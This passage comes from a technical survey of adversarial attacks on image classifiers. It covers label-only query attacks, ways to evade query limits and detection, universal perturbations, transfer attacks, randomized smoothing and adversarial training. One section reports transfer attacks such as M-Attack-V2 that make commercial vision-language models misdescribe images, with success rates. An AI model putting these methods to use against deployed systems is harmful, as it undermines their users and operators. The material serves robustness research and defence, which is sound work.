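Reaching an alignment of 0.1 on a photograph therefore takes about 2,400 queries. Keeping only the helpful steps takes about 4,700 according to the earlier calculation, and weighting every proposal by its exact effect on the score takes about 1,500. For a single direction estimate, yes-or-no answers require only $\pi/2$, or about 1.6, times as many queries as exact scores. Reaching the boundary first, and then estimating a new direction at each new boundary point, adds more queries than this.

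HopSkipJump works with rough estimates. Its first batch has 100 queries and later batches grow with $\sqrt{t}$, so 5,000 queries allow about 16 rounds on a photograph. By the formula, the estimates in these rounds have an alignment of only 0.02 to 0.04. The attack still makes progress because each round starts from the improved picture that the previous round produced.

The attack's convergence theorem concerns an idealized version with access to the exact gradient. Let $a_t$ be the cosine of the angle between the current perturbation and the gradient, so that $a_t = 1$ when the perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle. If the score is smooth, the gradient never vanishes on the boundary, and the step in round $t$ is the current distance times $t^{-q}$ with $q$ between 1/2 and 1, then

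$$0 \leq 1-a_t \leq c\,t^{\,q-1}$$

for some constant $c$. The right-hand side shrinks to zero, so the perturbation ends up at a right angle to the boundary. But the end point need not be the closest error, since a curved boundary can have many such points. The practical attack also uses $q = 1/2$, which is just outside the range that the theorem covers.

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on a ResNet-50 with 100 ImageNet pictures. They compared it with the Boundary Attack and with OPT, a method by Cheng and colleagues. OPT searches for the direction in which the boundary is closest, using binary search to measure the distance. The table gives the median L2 length of the perturbation after a fixed number of queries.

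| Attack | Goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | Any wrong label | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| OPT | Any wrong label | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| HopSkipJump | Any wrong label | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Boundary Attack | Chosen label | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| OPT | Chosen label | 84.38 | 71.83 | 53.78 |
| HopSkipJump | Chosen label | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

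A change of length 9.75 typically shifts each pixel value by about 6 brightness steps, and one of length 0.84 by about half a step. HopSkipJump did better with fewer than 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did with 20,000. Targeted attacks are much harder because the search has to stay inside the region of one particular class and may get stuck far from that region's closest point to the original image.

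### Newer attacks

Later methods reduce the number of queries mainly by choosing better directions or by using fewer queries for each comparison. In *Guessing Smart*, Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018) kept the Boundary Attack's acceptance rule but changed its proposals. They drew smooth random patterns instead of independent pixel noise, concentrated the changes where the current picture differed most from the original, and added gradients from a substitute network.

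In targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the original Boundary Attack succeeded on 33% within 15,000 queries. An attack counted as successful if its perturbation was shorter than 25.89, the length that results from changing every pixel value by 0.05. Smooth patterns alone raised the success rate to 57%, adding the focus on differing regions raised it to 80%, and all three changes together raised it to 85%. As with Square Attack, much of the improvement came from general knowledge about images.

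Another family of attacks changes every pixel value by the same amount, so the attacker chooses only the sign of each change. RayS, a 2020 attack by Jinghui Chen and Quanquan Gu, flips the signs in large blocks and then in smaller ones. It keeps a flip if the boundary is closer along the new direction, but measuring that distance takes about 10 queries. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) compares directions with fewer queries by testing two candidates at the same distance from the original image. If only one gives a wrong label, the boundary is closer in that direction, so the attack doesn't need to measure exactly where it is.

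If both candidates succeed, the attacker tries a shorter distance, and if both fail, a longer one. The best choice is the median of the likely boundary distances, because each candidate then has an even chance of success. If the two candidates are independent, one trial separates them half the time, so a comparison takes two trials, or four queries, on average. In the experiments, comparisons took between 3.4 and 3.9 queries. With an L-infinity budget of 0.05, this attack fooled a ResNet-50 on 99.3% of 1,000 pictures and needed 686 queries on average, compared with 1,244 for RayS.

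*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) builds on a way to compare two directions' distances to the decision boundary with one query. The attacker changes the current direction slightly and queries the point along the new direction at the old boundary distance. A wrong label there means the new direction reaches the boundary sooner. The attack combines many of these results into a gradient estimate and adds momentum, which carries information from earlier rounds into the next estimate. It needed fewer queries than 13 earlier methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

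Finding the first successful direction is a major obstacle for targeted attacks with small query budgets if the attacker can choose only the sign of each pixel's change. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) derived directions by keeping only the signs of the difference between the original picture and another picture. On ImageNet, 10.1% of the directions derived from pictures of the target class reached that class at one or more of 200 distances, compared with only 0.5% of those derived from unrelated pictures. Most directions derived from target-class pictures still failed because following the signs alone doesn't lead to the picture they came from.

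GuidedRay generates many varied directions from pictures of the target class, tests each with one query, and refines a successful one by flipping blocks of signs. At each budget from 500 to 5,000 queries, it had the highest success rate of the six attacks compared.

### Why published query counts disagree

Published results conflict on whether OPT improves on the Boundary Attack. Cheng and colleagues found OPT ahead on ImageNet, with an average length of 4.71 after about 127,000 queries, compared with 5.98 after about 123,000 for the Boundary Attack. Chen and colleagues found the Boundary Attack ahead at 20,000 queries, with a median length of 2.71. Both groups used a ResNet-50. Averages give more weight than medians to the few pictures on which an attack does badly, which may explain part of the difference between the two groups' lengths. Brunner and colleagues also found the Boundary Attack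 ahead, with a success rate of 33% after 15,000 queries, compared with 7% for OPT.

The results for HopSkipJump differ even more. Wang and colleagues report that it fooled their ResNet-50 on only 12.7% of pictures within 10,000 queries at an L-infinity budget of 0.05. In Chen and colleagues' own test, the median change after 5,000 queries was 0.017, so at least half the pictures met the 0.05 limit with half as many queries. Wang and colleagues' later comparison used more recent network weights, which may be harder to fool. They may also have run the L2 version, which does not minimize the largest single change.

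Average query counts can also make a weak attack look efficient. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, HopSkipJump used an average of 589 queries on VGG-19 but succeeded on only 29.5% of pictures. This average must exclude the failures, because counting each one at the 10,000-query limit would raise it above 7,000. An attack that succeeds only on easy pictures can therefore have a lower average than one that also succeeds on hard ones.

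Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 black-box attacks and found that authors often compare methods that rely on different information. One published score-based attack used four substitute networks and averaged 1,242 queries, while Square Attack averaged 2,317 without any substitutes. When the survey team used the same substitutes to generate Square Attack's first attempt on each picture, its average fell to 117 queries.

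They also showed that an attack can fail to benefit from extra information. In a targeted test, they adapted Square Attack to use the score of the top label, and it mostly did worse than an existing attack that used only the label. The researchers also recommend reporting running time, since an attack that makes few queries may need a lot of computation between them.

### The price of seeing only labels

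Label-only attacks need more queries than attacks that see scores, and the gap depends on how small the change to the picture has to be. With an L-infinity budget of 0.05, the label-only attack of Wang and colleagues averaged 686 queries on ResNet-50, about nine times as many as Square Attack needed with scores, and 418 on Inception v3, about twice as many, though the network weights and test pictures differed.

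Finding the smallest possible change takes far more passes through the network. The Boundary Attack made about 27,000 times as many as DeepFool. HopSkipJump needs considerably fewer than the Boundary Attack. Chen and colleagues report that 10,000 to 15,000 queries on ImageNet gave results comparable to those of white-box attacks, but they were comparing their untargeted attack with targeted white-box ones. Their targeted attack didn't match the white-box results within 25,000 queries.

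Targeted attacks succeed far more often with access to all the scores than with only the label. Suya and colleagues report that the best label-only attack succeeds 20% of the time after 10,000 queries, while attacks with access to all the scores succeed almost every time.

### Query limits, flagged queries and random answers

Limiting queries per minute is a weak defence by itself. Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests per minute when Chen and colleagues wrote their paper. At that rate, 20,000 queries take about 11 minutes and 1.2 million take about 11 hours. Charging for each query makes an attack more expensive, and the service's operator may also notice thousands of nearly identical pictures from one account.

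Some queries are riskier for the attacker than others. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) considers systems that detect harmful content, where each detection may lead to throttling or a suspended account. Existing label-only attacks trigger many detections because their probes around a boundary point are most informative when half of them fall on the detected side.

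The researchers redesigned several attacks to trigger between 1.5 and 7.3 times fewer detections, but some of the new versions need many more queries in total. For example, an attacker can search for the boundary by repeated halving, which takes few queries but may land on the detected side many times. Approaching the boundary in small steps from the undetected side takes more queries but triggers only one detection.

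A defender can also make the boundary harder to use by adding an "unknown" label for pictures that the network classifies with low confidence, as Chen and colleagues suggest. This separates the regions of the ordinary classes, so an attacker no longer finds a point where a tiny step leads directly from one class to another. But the service will also refuse to classify some ordinary pictures.

Even a small share of random answers disrupts HopSkipJump. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues randomly changed 5% of a network's answers on MNIST, the median distance between the original image and the altered one the attack found rose from 0.006 to 0.022 (distances are divided by the square root of the number of pixels). Repeating each query three times and taking the majority answer reduced the distance to 0.007, but at 10% noise the same method reduced it only to 0.013.

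Wrong answers do the most harm in the search for the boundary, where a single one sends the attacker to the wrong half of the line. With 26 halvings and a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one mistake is about 74%. The direction estimate is much less sensitive because it averages many answers. By the researchers' formula, a 5% error rate increases the number of queries needed for the same accuracy by only 23%.

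PopSkipJump replaces repeated halving with a statistical model of how the probability of each answer changes along the line. It queries the point expected to be most informative and uses the estimated noise level to set the number of queries for the next direction estimate. It still reached a distance of 0.006 with 5% or 10% of answers changed.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested defences that randomly switch off parts of the network, add noise to the picture, or crop and resize it. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, PopSkipJump found changes about as small as HopSkipJump found on the undefended networks. The defences therefore barely increased the size of the change an attacker needs, but finding it took more queries, up to a million per picture at high noise levels.

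## Perturbations that work across many inputs and models

The attacks described so far start a new search for every picture. But a single perturbation can change a network's answer on most pictures, including ones not used to find it. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) gives a method for finding such a perturbation.

### Building a universal perturbation

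The method starts with a set of training pictures and a perturbation $v$ of zero, then repeats three steps:

1. Add $v$ to the next picture $x_i$. If the network's label changes, go on to the following picture.
2. If the label stays the same, find the smallest further change $\Delta v_i$ that takes $x_i + v$ across the decision boundary. The researchers used DeepFool for this.
3. Replace $v$ with $\Pi(v + \Delta v_i)$, where $\Pi$ is the same projection as in PGD.

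The search ends once $v$ fools a large enough share of the set. A correction for one picture can undo an earlier success, so the search may take several passes.

The researchers used 10,000 ImageNet training pictures to build each perturbation and the 50,000 validation pictures to test it. With brightness measured from 0 to 255, they limited each perturbation to an L-infinity norm of 10 or an L2 norm of 2,000. The pictures have an average L2 norm of about 50,000.

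The table gives the percentage of validation images whose label changed. The last column shows the results of applying a single L-infinity perturbation, computed on VGG-19, to every network.

| Network | Own perturbation, L2 budget | Own perturbation, L-infinity budget | VGG-19's perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% | 57.2% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% | 64.0% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% | 73.5% |
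| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% | 53.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% | 58.0% |

On CaffeNet, random noise with the same L2 norm of 2,000 changed the label of only 10% of the pictures. Most of these pictures were probably unusually close to a boundary. The researchers estimated that, for noise of this length, the boundary near a typical picture is ten standard deviations away.

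Computing a universal perturbation doesn't require many training pictures. One computed from 500 pictures, or one for every two classes, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation set. A network can also have more than one universal perturbation. Five computed for GoogLeNet, each from a different ordering of the pictures, were almost perpendicular to one another.

### Why one perturbation works on many pictures

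To test whether the boundaries near different pictures face related directions, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the shortest adversarial perturbation for each of many validation pictures, which gives the direction of the nearest boundary. Most of these directions lay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the pictures have. If the directions were unrelated, a universal perturbation would have to be about as long as random noise.

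A random vector of length 2,000 drawn from the 100 most important dimensions of this subspace fooled the network on nearly 38% of a new set of pictures, almost four times as many as ordinary noise of the same length.

The flat-boundary formula gives a similar figure. The researchers estimate that a typical picture is about 52 units from its boundary. A random vector of length 2,000 in 100 dimensions typically moves the picture $2{,}000/\sqrt{100} = 200$ units along any one direction in the subspace, so it crosses the boundary with probability $\Phi(-52/200)$, or about 40%. The close match is partly luck, since the distances vary and the true directions lie only partly within the subspace. Ordinary noise would need a length of about 78,000 units, more than that of the average picture, to have a component of length 2,000 in those 100 dimensions.

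An attacker can therefore learn useful directions from other pictures before seeing the one to be altered. Sutton and colleagues prove that high dimension also helps a perturbation carry over from one input to another. In their model of two overlapping balls with a flat boundary between the centres, take two random points from the same ball. Consider all the perturbations that push the first point past the boundary by more than $\gamma$. If the points are uniformly distributed, the probability that every one of these perturbations also changes the label of the second point is at least

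$$\left(1-\left(1-\frac{\gamma^2}{4}\right)^{d/2}\right)^2.$$

For $\gamma = 0.02$ and 150,528 dimensions, this is about 99.9%. In three dimensions, it is almost zero, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee. In high dimensions, nearly all the points in a ball are about equally far from the boundary. In 150,528 dimensions, the standard deviation of that distance is only about 0.0026, so a perturbation that takes one point 0.02 past the boundary is long enough for almost all the others.

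A more general version of the theorem allows other distributions and an uneven boundary, but the perturbation then has to go far enough past the boundary to clear its bumps. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the many boundaries of a 1,000-class network face in similar directions, and neither version explains why. The theorem also covers only one classifier, so it doesn't explain why the perturbation computed for VGG-19 fooled five other networks.

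### Transfer to other models

In a transfer attack, the attacker can optimize the perturbation on one or more source models, which need not do the same job as the target. Many recent attacks use CLIP encoders as source models. These encoders turn pictures into lists of numbers and learn to match each picture with its caption. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, often use such an encoder to process the images.

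Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, measured how much adding source models helps. They computed universal perturbations with an L-infinity budget of 12/255 and tested them on nine encoders not used in the search. Averaged over eight image collections, the perturbations removed 48.4% of the targets' accuracy with one source encoder, 69.2% with 16 and 75.6% with 64. To save computation, they used only a quarter of the available encoders at each step, mostly those that the current perturbation fooled least.

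The same perturbations affected complete vision-language models, but less evenly. On a standard set of photographs, the version with 64 sources lowered BLIP-2's caption score by 64.1%, while the version with one source lowered it by 18.9%. For LLaVA-7B, the reductions were 29.6% and 9.4%.

These attacks were untargeted. A targeted attack on a vision-language model aims to make the model describe one picture as if it were another. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such method, M-Attack. It repeatedly takes random crops of the two pictures and changes the first picture so that several source encoders give the crops similar representations. M-Attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

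Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found that M-Attack's gradients from successive steps were almost perpendicular, even when the crops overlapped heavily. Their M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients from ten crops at each step. Averaging keeps the part of the gradient that all the crops share, while the parts specific to one crop tend to cancel.

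They tested both methods on current commercial models with 100 image pairs, a budget of 16/255 and 300 steps. A language model judged whether each answer was similar enough to a description of the target image. The table gives the success rates, along with the best results of AttackVLM, an older method that uses one encoder at a time.

| Target model | AttackVLM, one encoder | M-Attack, several encoders | M-Attack-V2, four encoders | M-Attack-V2, six source models |
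|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2% | 40% | 60% | 73% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3% | 40% | 61% | 75% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 24% | 76% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 85% | 97% | 99% |
| Grok 4.7 | 5% | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2% | 88% | 95% | 99% |

With only 100 pairs, differences of a few percentage points mean little. In a larger test with 1,000 pairs, M-Attack-V2 with four encoders succeeded on 53% of pairs against GPT-6 Astra and 97% against Grok 4.7. The definition of success is also fairly loose. When the researchers required every keyword for the target picture to appear in the answer, the rates in the 100-pair test fell to 20% for GPT-6 Astra and 48% for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

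In a separate series of tests on GPT-6 Astra, M-Attack-V2's success rate fell from 68% with a perturbation budget of 16/255 to 44% with 8/255 and 13% with 4/255.

AttackVLM differs from the newer methods in more than its number of source models, so *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison by testing one attack on GPT-4o with different sets of source models. The attack succeeded 13% of the time with one source model, 16% with another, and 41% with both. Adding two more models raised the rate only to 45%. But an ensemble doesn't guarantee transfer. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, another method that averaged over three CLIP encoders succeeded no more than 4% of the time on any of the six commercial models.

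Attacks also succeed more often when the source resembles the target. In *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), the success rate was 55.4% when the source encoder matched the target's and 19.6% when it was a very different kind of encoder.

One source model can be enough for an untargeted attack. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) used a single older model, ALBEF, to spoil other models' captions. The attack succeeded on about 68% of pictures for Claude-3.5 and 67% for GPT-4o. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) also used ALBEF as the source model, but altered both pictures and captions, then asked commercial models whether each pair matched. The best attack succeeded 72.4% of the time on GPT-4.1 Mini and 49.5% on GPT-5 Mini.

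### Shared features or flaws in one network

*Adversarial examples are not bugs, they are features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed an explanation for transfer. It argued that pictures contain patterns that help predict the correct label but that people don't use, and that small changes can reverse these patterns. Networks trained on similar pictures learn many of the same patterns, so a perturbation that alters the shared patterns can fool all of these networks.

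Their main evidence was an experiment that Nakkiran (2019) repeated on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. Nakkiran perturbed each training picture until a network assigned it to the next class in the list, then relabelled the picture with that class. A second network, trained only on these pictures, correctly classified 23.7% of ordinary test pictures when the training pictures had L-infinity perturbations and 33.2% when they had L2 perturbations. Guessing would give 10%. The visible objects in the training pictures never matched their new labels, so the network must have learned the correct associations from the perturbations.

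Nakkiran then showed that other adversarial inputs contain no such patterns. Besides the network under attack, he trained ten more on the same task. Each step of his attack lowered the sum of the first network's loss for the wrong target label and the other ten networks' average loss for the correct label. The search therefore favoured changes that fooled only the first network.

With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the resulting perturbations fooled the first network 98.6% of the time but transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD perturbations. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with the new perturbations, the second network classified 2.5% of ordinary test images correctly.

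He also built a task in which the correct classes have no fragile patterns. The pictures were either almost black or almost white, and 10% of the training labels were wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel value, but a network that had memorized the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test picture after changes of 0.01.

Ilyas and his co-authors replied that they had never meant to attribute all adversarial inputs to useful features. They also argued that Nakkiran's results strengthen the evidence for a link between features and transfer, because the second network learned nothing useful from the perturbations that didn't transfer.

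There is therefore little disagreement about transfer itself. Some adversarial inputs exploit a flaw in a single network, but ordinary gradient attacks often find patterns that many networks share. Huang and colleagues' perturbations also reflect the training data. Those computed on encoders trained on satellite and aerial images resemble such images. Shared patterns may also explain why using several source models helps, since a search over many models favours changes that affect all of them.

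Shared features and geometry can both help explain why some perturbations work across many inputs and models. If a network relies on the same fragile patterns in many pictures, the boundaries near those pictures may face in similar directions, and other networks that rely on those patterns may have similar boundaries.

### Reusing the result of one search

An attacker who has a universal perturbation can apply it to another picture with one addition per pixel value and no queries. Square Attack would need about 73,000 queries to attack 1,000 pictures on ResNet-50. A universal perturbation computed on another network needs none, although it will fail on some of the pictures. Because the search runs entirely on that other network, the target's query limits and systems for flagging suspicious queries can't interrupt it.

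Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, tested whether a single perturbation works across both pictures and models. For each of 100 target pictures, they used open encoders and 20 other pictures to compute one perturbation. They added it to 30 new pictures and showed these to commercial models. The resulting description was similar to the target picture's 61.7% of the time on GPT-4o and 56.7% on Gemini-2.0, but only 15.9% on a Claude model.

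Perturbations made for individual pictures are much harder to reuse. Against GPT-4o, M-Attack succeeded on 91.2% of the pictures it was optimized on, but its perturbations worked on only 3.4% of new pictures. With Lu and colleagues' own method, the success rate on new pictures rose from 9.0% when the search used two source pictures to 27.0% with five and 61.7% with 20.

The tiny probabilities calculated for random noise describe independent draws, so they don't predict how often a model will receive a perturbation that someone has already found. That depends on how many people have the perturbation and choose to use it. Huang and colleagues, for example, published a collection of universal perturbations for testing models, so anyone can apply one without repeating the search. Attackers of language models can likewise reuse token strings that work on many prompts.

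Defenders can also train a network on known perturbations, but an attacker can then search for new ones. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues continued training VGG-F on pictures altered with ten universal perturbations. A new perturbation computed for the retrained network fooled it on 76.2% of validation pictures, down from 93.7% before retraining. After they repeated the procedure, the figure was 80.0%.

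## What noise tests and adversarial training can and cannot establish

A network can pass a random-noise test almost perfectly and still fail on every picture under attack. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 normally on CIFAR-10, then added noise to the test pictures, changing each pixel value by a random amount of up to 0.03. For pictures the network had classified correctly, it kept the right label on 97.64% of the noisy copies. For about 90% of those pictures, it kept the label on at least 99% of the copies. The network's accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of three gradient attacks plus Square Attack, was 0%.

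If a network keeps its label on all 2,000 noisy copies of a photograph, we can be 95% confident that the chance of a single copy failing is below about 3 in 2,000, or 0.15%. The flat-boundary formula then puts the boundary at least $2.97\sigma$ away, assuming the boundary is flat and the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ on every value. For $\sigma = 0.25$, the test rules out only boundaries closer than 0.74, although the noise has a length of about 97. A million copies without a failure would raise that distance only to 1.13.

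If the boundary is curved, even this modest conclusion fails, because a thin spike of misclassified inputs could reach almost to the photograph while hardly any noisy copies landed in it.

### Randomized smoothing

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) change the classifier so that noise gives a guarantee without any assumptions about the boundary. Their smoothed classifier makes many noisy copies of a picture, runs each through an ordinary network, and outputs the class that the network returns most often.

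Suppose the network returns the top class with a probability of at least $p$, where $p$ is more than one half. In a simplified form that treats all the other classes as one, their theorem guarantees that no change shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

alters the smoothed answer. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58. The noise on an ImageNet photograph is about 167 times as long as that, yet the guarantee covers every direction, including any that an attacker could compute from gradients.

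The proof is a worst-case argument over all networks that give the top class a probability of $p$ on noisy copies of the original picture. For a given attacker's change $\delta$, the network that loses the most probability when the picture moves by $\delta$ has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. By the flat-boundary formula, this boundary is at a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the original picture. If $\delta$ is shorter than that, the moved picture is still on the correct side, and so are more than half of its noisy copies. Any other boundary shape leaves the top class with at least as large a share. The radius is also the best possible, because for any longer change some network with the same probabilities would give a different smoothed answer.

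The guarantee applies only to the majority vote. The network whose outputs are counted as votes may still have adversarial inputs very close to the original picture.

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. They used 100 noisy copies to pick the top class and another 100,000 to find a lower limit on $p$ with 99.9% confidence. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph with a ResNet-50. Even if the network assigns all 100,000 copies to the top class, the radius cannot exceed about $3.8\sigma$, and ten times as many copies would raise that cap only to about $4.35\sigma$.

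The table gives their results on 500 ImageNet test pictures. A picture counts as certified if the smoothed classifier labels it correctly and the guarantee covers every change up to the given length.

| Noise per value ($\sigma$) | Accuracy without an attack | L2 length of the change | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
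| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

These are small changes. A perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly over a photograph, moves each value by a third of a brightness step. Moving every value by 4/255, a common L-infinity limit on ImageNet, gives a length of 6.1, about twice the longest in the table. Stronger noise would extend the guarantee to longer perturbations, but it also hides more of the picture.

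Randomized smoothing only needs good evidence that noisy copies of an input rarely get a different label, and the number of samples this takes does not depend on the dimension. Sutton and colleagues argue that defences based on random noise need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension. That is true of a method that has to find a noisy copy with a different label, but randomized smoothing does not have to find one.

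### Training on noise

An ordinary network would do badly on pictures with such strong noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy pictures. Noise training achieves much less without the vote.

Sutton and colleagues trained networks on their two-class CIFAR-10 tasks, adding fresh noise to each picture every time it was used. In one set of runs, the noise moved each value in the picture by up to 0.1, 0.5 or 1.0. In another, they drew the noise from a ball whose radius gave it about the same overall length. They conclude that even large noise barely reduced the share of pictures open to attack, while accuracy fell sharply. However, their measure counts any successful change up to a length of 5, so it would show no improvement if a network's boundaries had moved from 1 unit away to 3.

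Zhang and colleagues compared several kinds of training on the same ResNet-18. In the table, "worst noise" means training that draws several random perturbations per picture and gives extra weight to those with the highest loss. The two noise columns cover only pictures that the network classified correctly without noise.

| Training | Clean pictures | Noise up to 0.03 | Noise up to 0.12 | 20 steps of PGD | AutoAttack |
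|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 0% | 0% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 0.05% | about 0% |
| Worst noise | 89.91% | 98.67% | 68.27% | 33.45% | about 0% |
| PGD adversarial training | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 49.46% | 46.34% |

Uniform noise reduced this network's clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. Sutton and colleagues found a large loss, and the difference is probably due to the size of the noise, which seems to have been only about 0.03 per value in this experiment.

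The flat-boundary formula suggests why training on noisy copies does so little against attacks. Uniform noise of up to 0.03 has a standard deviation of about 0.017 per value. Once a boundary is 0.07 away, or four standard deviations, only about 3 in 100,000 noisy copies cross it, so training has almost no errors left to correct. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 picture a Euclidean distance of up to 1.74. Noise of up to 1.0 per value could push the boundary beyond that distance, but it would also obscure the picture.

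Training on attacks does protect against random noise. In the table, the network trained on PGD attacks handled random noise better than the networks trained on noise, and its lead was largest for strong noise. Its main drawback was a loss of 11 percentage points in clean accuracy.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

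$$\min_\theta\; \operatorname*{average}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\leq\epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\right].$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the defender's. Since nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, training approximates it with an attack:

1. Take a batch of training pictures.
2. Run several steps of projected gradient descent against the current network to find a damaging change to each picture.
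3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures, with their original labels.
4. Repeat with the next batch, attacking the updated network.

Each attack step adds a forward and a backward pass, so adversarial training with ten steps takes about 11 times as much computation as ordinary training. Using a single step takes much less computation, but it can leave the network with almost no protection against iterated attacks, as happened with the Inception network that Kurakin and colleagues trained this way.

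Accuracy can collapse in this way because a one-step attack checks the loss at only one point. Suppose the loss along the attack direction is low at the original picture, high halfway to the edge of the budget and low again at the edge. A full step lands at the edge and fails, although half a step would have fooled the network. Training against one-step attacks can therefore lower the measured loss by changing the loss surface near the points where single steps land, while leaving errors elsewhere within the budget. An attacker who recomputes the gradient along the way can still find them.

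One-step training doesn't always collapse. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained an ImageNet network with one-step attacks throughout and measured 50.6% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. Using three steps in the final stage of training raised this only to 52.5%. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022), the largest network did worse than a smaller one against a multi-step attack after one-step training, but two-step training put it ahead. Only a test with a multi-step attack can show which of these outcomes occurred.

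### The best results so far

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks hardened networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the leaderboard's 186 models with ordinary networks. The table gives the top entry in each category as of July 2026, when the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024.

| Pictures | Budget | Accuracy under attack | Clean accuracy | Best ordinary network, clean accuracy |
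|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | L-infinity, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

All four entries use a method from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) that modifies a network's internal features after adversarial training. The method doesn't make an ordinary network robust by itself.

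Two other results can be compared with the leaderboard. Wang and colleagues reached 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet at the same budget, using a billion-parameter network trained on more than a billion images. On CIFAR-10, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, reached 74.97% robust accuracy at 8/255, with a clean accuracy of 95.76%.

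For comparison, Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network kept 45.8% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at the same budget. Extra data accounts for much of the progress since then. Wu and colleagues mixed real CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial ones from an image generator. One of their smaller networks had 56.85% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD when trained only on real pictures, and 73.77% when nine tenths of its training pictures were artificial.

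Further scaling may not close the remaining gap. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) predict from the trend across models and datasets that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. From a small test with people, they estimate that human accuracy on the attacked pictures would level off at about the same point. Some changes within the 8/255 budget alter these tiny pictures so much that the original label no longer fits. A network that gives such a picture a different label hasn't necessarily made a mistake, so 100% is the wrong target for this budget.

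A stronger attack could still lower the leaderboard figures, but not the certified accuracies from randomized smoothing, which are already lower and cover smaller changes to the input.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking means that a network's gradient is missing, random or misleading. It can make a gradient attack fail even when the network still has adversarial inputs near every picture.

A defence might round each pixel value to one of eight levels before classification. A tiny change to a value usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. But a larger change still alters the rounded value and can fool the network. An attacker can get around the defence by keeping the rounding in the forward pass and ignoring it in the backward pass. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but accurate enough to guide the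 attack over many steps.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, developed this technique and two others. If a defence changes the picture at random before classifying it, the attacker averages the gradient over many random changes. If a defence uses a long chain of computations that makes the gradient vanish or explode, the attacker searches over different variables, for which the gradient does neither.

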